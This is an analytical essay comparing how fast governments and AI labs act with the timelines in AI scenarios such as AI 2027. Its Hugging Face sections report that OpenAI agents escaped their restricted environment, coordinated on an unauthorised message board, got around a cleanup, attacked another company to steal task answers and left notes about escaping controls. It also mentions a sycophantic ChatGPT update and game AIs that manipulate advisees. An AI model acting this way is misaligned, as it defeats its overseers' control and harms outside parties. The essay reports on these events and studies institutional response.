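Officials know which department has to agree to an order and which promised capability doesn't exist, details a novelist might miss. But many of the players in these exercises are not officials. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. One run had a single official among 12 players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's later exercise on an AI-designed virus, which involved 119 people over ten runs, again a mixture of senior officials, analysts and other experts.

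Players of Intelligence Rising were mostly people already interested in AI, from student groups to AI companies. They knew the technology better than the roles they played. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one, so they may also have struggled to imagine how AI would change the presidency.

The crises in RAND's exercises take place 12 to 18 months ahead, and players are instructed to assume that national politics is much as it is today. That makes sense for a crisis so soon, but it means that players who act like present-day officials are following their instructions. The results therefore can't show how a government would work after years of living with AGI.

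These exercises mostly lack good AI advisers. In Robot Insurgency, human experts give the briefings and the players' staffs present prepared options. In AI Futures Project's games, important characters come to depend on AI advisers, but a person playing the AI supplies the advice, and the AI may be pursuing its own goals. The games are useful for exploring manipulation, but they cannot show how much faster a committee would work with honest help. A human player also cannot think at 50 times human speed, and Adler admitted that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's.

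The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compares a human National Security Council with one run by AI in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. In every turn, the AI council produced a list of recommendations that covered nearly every angle. Its priorities hardly changed during the game, while the human council gradually turned from immediate provocations to longer-term strategy. Today's models are far stronger, so the comparison is weak evidence of the quality of their advice. Even so, officials who have to read a recommendation on every angle could take longer to decide than officials with three options.

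RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations, enough to test this. It could give a strong AI adviser to a randomly chosen half of its groups and record how many minutes each committee takes to agree on a recommendation. It could also vary the gap between turns, with some groups meeting again after one day of game time and others after a month, and see which recommendations change with the length of the gap.

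## How quickly governments and companies have acted

Unlike tabletop exercises, past decisions can show how long a real decision takes, although they were made in a world without AGI. In the table, the time given for each ordinary law starts at an earlier legislative step, because no single event triggered the law.

| Start | Decision | Lag | Nearest case in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021: the European Commission proposes the AI Act | 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months | None |
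| 29 September 2024: California's governor vetoes the AI safety bill SB 1047 | 29 September 2025: he signs a narrower one, SB 53 | 1 year | *AI 2027* has essentially no regulation |
| 6 March 1933: President Roosevelt closes the banks | 9 March 1933: Emergency Banking Act | 3 days | Competing AIs: a law within two months of four hospital deaths |
| 15 September 2008: Lehman Brothers fails | 3 October 2008: bank rescue law | 18 days | The same |
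| 13 March 2020: President Trump declares a COVID emergency | 27 March 2020: CARES Act | 14 days | The same |
| 23 January 2025: Trump orders an AI action plan within 180 days | 23 July 2025: the White House publishes it | 181 days | None |
| 25 April 2025: OpenAI releases an update that makes ChatGPT flatter its users | 28 April 2025: OpenAI starts to withdraw it | 3 days | None |
| Late May 2026: an OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board | 4 July 2026: OpenAI deletes the messages | 5–6 weeks | OpenBrain and the government take about 30 days over Agent-4 |
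| 16 July 2026: the AI platform Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents | 15 October 2026: a White House task force adopts its charter | 91 days | *AI 2027*: an Oversight Committee within a month of a leak |
| The same | A federal law on the most advanced AI | None after 141 days (4 December) | *AI 2027*: subpoenas, but no law |

The technology changed partway through the European Union's slow process of writing its AI Act. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the Commission proposed the law, and the EU "scrambled" to make it cover generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, and the rules for general-purpose models didn't start to apply until August 2025.

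The action plan took 181 days because the President had asked for it within 180. An AI adviser could have drafted it much sooner, but officials might still have published it in July. Similarly, if a report in a scenario takes six months, that may have little to do with how long the work takes.

### A law in a day

Congress met on 9 March 1933, and by that evening both chambers had passed the Emergency Banking Act and Roosevelt had signed it. The House debated it for no more than 40 minutes, and most members had not read a copy. Officials left over from the previous administration had already drafted much of the bill, and its first section approved steps the President had already taken. The three-day lag also depends on the starting date. It becomes 23 days if counted from 14 February, when Michigan closed its banks.

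The CARES Act sent money to households and businesses during the COVID pandemic. The President signed it on 27 March 2020, eight days after the Senate's Republican leader introduced the first version of its text. Congress's official record lists an introduction date of 24 January 2019 because the Senate used an unrelated House bill about a health insurance tax, H.R. 748, and replaced its text. Counting from that date gives a misleading lag of 428 days.

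These laws are evidence against the idea that Congress's procedures make it slow. *AI 2027* calls the legislature "too slow" in a footnote, but Congress has passed a major law in a day without any help from AI. An author who wants Congress to take a year to respond to an AI emergency therefore has to explain why its members don't treat it as an emergency or can't agree on what to do.

The House rejected the bank rescue on 29 September 2008, share prices fell sharply, and it passed a revised version four days later. In all three crises the remedy was also fairly familiar, since governments had lent and spent money before. Members of Congress who were just as frightened of a misaligned AI might have much less idea what to vote for.

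People also remember these laws because they passed quickly. A list of famous emergency laws leaves out the emergencies in which Congress did nothing, so it shows how fast a legislature can act rather than how fast it usually does. A law that passes quickly may also take longer to have an effect. Banks began reopening four days after the 1933 Act, but the first CARES payments took until mid-April to reach households, longer than Congress had spent writing the law.

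### From the Hugging Face attack to a task force

The attack on Hugging Face is a fairer test of response speed, because it belongs in the record whether or not anyone responded quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their restricted environment and got into other companies' systems. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and around 700 took part in the attack, an attempt to steal the answers to a task.

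| Date | What happened | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 0 |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were responsible | 4 |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes a first account | 5 |
| 23 July | The White House says it is monitoring the incident; House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | 7 |
| 4 August | News breaks that 15 state attorneys general have told OpenAI to keep its records | 19 |
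| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports | 41 |
| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation | 55 |
| 29 September | AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | 75 |
| 4 October | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" | 80 |
| 15 October | The task force meets and adopts its charter | 91 |
| 31 December | Its deadline for AI developers to hire outside safety auditors | 168 |
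| 12 February 2027 | Its 120-day window closes | 211 |

Officials reacted quickly at first but committed to nothing. A week after the disclosure, the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*) and the FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). The state attorneys general were more specific, and the records they wanted included notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*).

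Hawley's investigation is harder to time because he cites several events. In *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), the senator says he is acting on "new, disturbing evidence". He complains that OpenAI left important details out of its August report and gave the outside investigators too little to work with. He also cites warnings that Anthropic researchers had posted that same week, one of them while resigning. He acted 55 days after the disclosure, 14 days after the reports and a day or two after the posts. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer.

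The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

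Trump announced the task force five days after the signing, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The task force adopted its charter on the 91st day. The invented regulator described at the start also took 91 days to vote for a binding order. At its first meeting, the task force asked the President's science advisers for a report assessing the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

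The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification. But Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, notes that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules, and that one of the leaders still has to build the system through which companies will report incidents. The task force's first case was a different incident, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, and it arrived before the government had a procedure for the previous one.

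*AI 2027* depicts a White House that acts considerably faster than the real one did after the Hugging Face attack. In the scenario, a committee with power over OpenBrain, the leading company, exists in October 2027, within a month of the leak. The fictional government is responding to more frightening news, and it already has a contract with OpenBrain that it can amend. The real administration had no such contract to use, or didn't think of using one. Even so, the comparison gives little support to the idea that the scenario exaggerates how slowly officials act.

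The real timeline is also more complicated than one government responding to one event. Attitudes in Washington had been changing since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among officials who had spent months dismissing such risks. The accord and the task force may have been responses to Mythos as much as to Hugging Face, in which case the lag was closer to six months than three.

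### What held Congress up

The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large AI developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. In a press release from Trahan's office, another sponsor mentioned a system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week".

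The bill's sponsors had published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, about seven weeks earlier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute, calls seven weeks from draft to bill "astounding" for Congress and lists what changed. Companies' deadline for reporting a serious incident fell from 15 days to 72 hours. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, including inside the company that built it, for 45 days at first and then for 90 more.

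This resembles the start of the competing-AIs scenario, in which Congress is already debating a bill when a disaster kills four people, and passes it within two months. In reality, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. No deaths have been reported from the real incident, which may partly explain why Congress has moved more slowly than in the scenario.

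Senate talks on AI safety went from optimism to deadlock in less than three weeks. On 10 September, Gold (2026) expected senators from both parties to introduce a bill as early as the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Six days later, Everett and Gold (2026) considered the chance to act before the November elections essentially gone (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). By 29 September, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

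No adviser could have moved the election, which started to matter about seven weeks before anyone voted. But the date alone does not explain the delay, because Congress could have stayed in Washington and kept working, as it did in March 2020, eight months before an election.

Individual senators also tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once if no senator objects. John Kennedy, a Republican, failed to pass an AI "kill switch" bill this way in September, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to advance an AI safety bill, but a Republican objected. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that two of Warner's other bills passed the Senate, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service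 at the tax agency.

So the Senate could pass bills quickly that autumn, and the AI bills failed because somebody opposed them. This is evidence for "too divided" in AI 2027's footnote and against "too slow". The footnote's appeal to secrecy is also weaker, because the Hugging Face attack was widely known within a week and the remaining secrecy did not stop members from drafting detailed bills. Hawley held a hearing on rogue agents on 30 September, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that his call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House.

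By 4 December, members had put forward three major proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, now without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

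The draft SAFE AI Act also has two speeds. Its emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this split the draft's biggest problem, but it is at least a deliberate choice about which decisions can't wait, and most of the scenarios lack anything like it. The sponsors, Trahan and Schiff, have yet to introduce the draft as a bill. If they do and it doesn't pass before a new Congress meets in January 2027, it will expire and they will have to introduce it again.

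Hashim and colleagues add that the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law. If the White House can already get companies to wait for its approval, the executive branch has done informally what Congress was still debating. AI 2027 also depicts the executive branch acting before Congress does.

### OpenAI's fast and slow decisions

OpenAI had its first chance to act about seven weeks before Hugging Face did. An internal team noticed an agent using the message board in late May, according to Jackson and Ford, and *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company failed to act on several such signs. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the later dates, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI cleaned up on 4 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage,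 but the agents found another way to communicate on 8 July. OpenAI started investigating the wider break-in on 19 July. It learned of its own part in the Hugging Face attack only when it asked that company to cancel some stolen credentials, which Hugging Face had already done.

OpenAI's staff took five or six weeks to act on the first sign, and the agents got around the remedy in four days. The staff's delay matches AI 2027's account of OpenBrain fairly well, although OpenBrain's leaders understood their warning and argued about it, while OpenAI's staff apparently did not see how serious theirs was. A good AI monitor might have shortened the delay a great deal, since most of it was the time it took to notice the problem.

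A legal reporting deadline would have helped less. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit is of little use while a company doesn't know it has something to report, and OpenAI published its first account a day after it understood what had happened.

OpenAI can move much faster when the problem is in a product. In April 2025, it began withdrawing a flattering ChatGPT update three days after releasing it. According to the company, some expert testers had felt before the launch that something was off, but it released the update anyway because other results looked good.

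Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so users waited between two and seven weeks longer than planned for a new model. That delay is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law, but it isn't trivial for OpenAI, which in 2025 took 97 days to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and 29 days to go from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

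OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is evidence that a company in a race will sometimes wait. In the Intelligence Rising games, however, no team about to deploy the most advanced AI chose to delay it for safety. OpenAI was also deciding on a public release, whereas OpenBrain's executives had to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 for research inside the company, and the Hugging Face agents were an internal matter too. Companies have stronger reasons to act quickly on products, because customers complain and journalists write about them within hours.

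### Twice as fast, not fifty times

These lags would have mattered far more if research had moved as fast as it does in AI 2027. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the estimate closely.

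The doubling and the 50-fold research speed-up of September 2027 do not measure the same thing:

| | METR's estimate | AI 2027's research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| What gets faster | Models' improvement on well-specified tasks | Discovery of better algorithms |
| Compared with | The same company in an earlier period | The same research without AI help |
| Effect of extra computing power | Included | Left out |

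In AI 2027, algorithms account for about half of AI progress, so a research speed-up of s makes overall progress about (s + 1)/2 times as fast. Progress is twice as fast when s is 3, the speed-up AI 2027 gives for early 2027. By this rough conversion, Anthropic was slightly ahead of the fictional schedule in October 2026.

The conversion could easily be wrong in either direction. AI already gave researchers some help in 2024 and 2025, so a comparison with those years understates its total effect. Some of the recent gain must have come from other sources, such as more chips, which would make the estimate of 3 too high. Progress on well-specified tasks may also be a poor guide to progress on research problems that nobody has specified. None of these corrections is likely to raise the estimate from 3 to 50.

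At twice the pace of 2024–25, the 91 days between Hugging Face's disclosure and the task force's charter were equivalent to about six months of progress. If research sped up 50-fold, they would be equivalent to about twelve and a half years of work on algorithms. The SAFE AI Act's 18 months would be equivalent to three years at double the pace and 75 years at 50 times the pace, unless research reached its limits first.

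No government has had to make decisions while AI research moved as fast as it does in most of the scenarios. Officials might hurry, as they did in 1933, or they might respond more slowly to the tenth alarming report in a month than to the first. The record is a good guide to how American institutions treat AI while it improves at about its present speed, but it becomes a weaker guide as research speeds up.

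### AI inside the government

AI advice will speed up governments only if they use it. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) argues that the American federal government is falling behind private companies in adopting AI, and that a growing gap would leave the government unable to deal with the problems AI causes. The paper also warns against careless adoption, since a government that has waited too long may have to buy and trust unfamiliar systems during a crisis.

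Official counts show that government use of AI grew quickly from a low base. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that reported uses of AI at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. A tool that summarises emails counts the same as one that helps decide who gets a benefit, so these inventories don't show how many decisions AI has influenced or sped up.

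ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. The department's top lawyer told staff that drafting a rule should take no more than 20 minutes, and wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Drafting is the part of a decision that AI shortens most easily. Present rules still require the White House review and then, usually, a period for public comment.

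This is closer to an AI adviser than anything the President's staff use in AI 2027's account of autumn 2027, and it came more than a year and a half earlier. Scenarios that leave AI out of government offices until their last few months are therefore already out of date. They may still be right about the highest offices, where decisions are rarer and people have more reason to distrust the advice.

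### Grading AI 2027 on government

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had been very roughly 65% as fast as it had forecast. Almost no political predictions were due for grading, because the first important government decisions in AI 2027's decision log come in mid and late 2026.

AI 2027 places one of those later decisions, the Department of Defense contracting directly with OpenBrain, in late 2026, with bureaucracy slowing the integration. The real department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, about ten weeks after the scenario appeared and more than a year earlier than it predicted. In July, the department offered similar contracts to Anthropic, Google and xAI. These contracts don't show how quickly the military can integrate the systems, so the scenario may still prove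 right about procurement rules slowing that step. But AI 2027 predicted faster AI progress in 2025 than occurred, and expected the military to start buying AI much later than it did.
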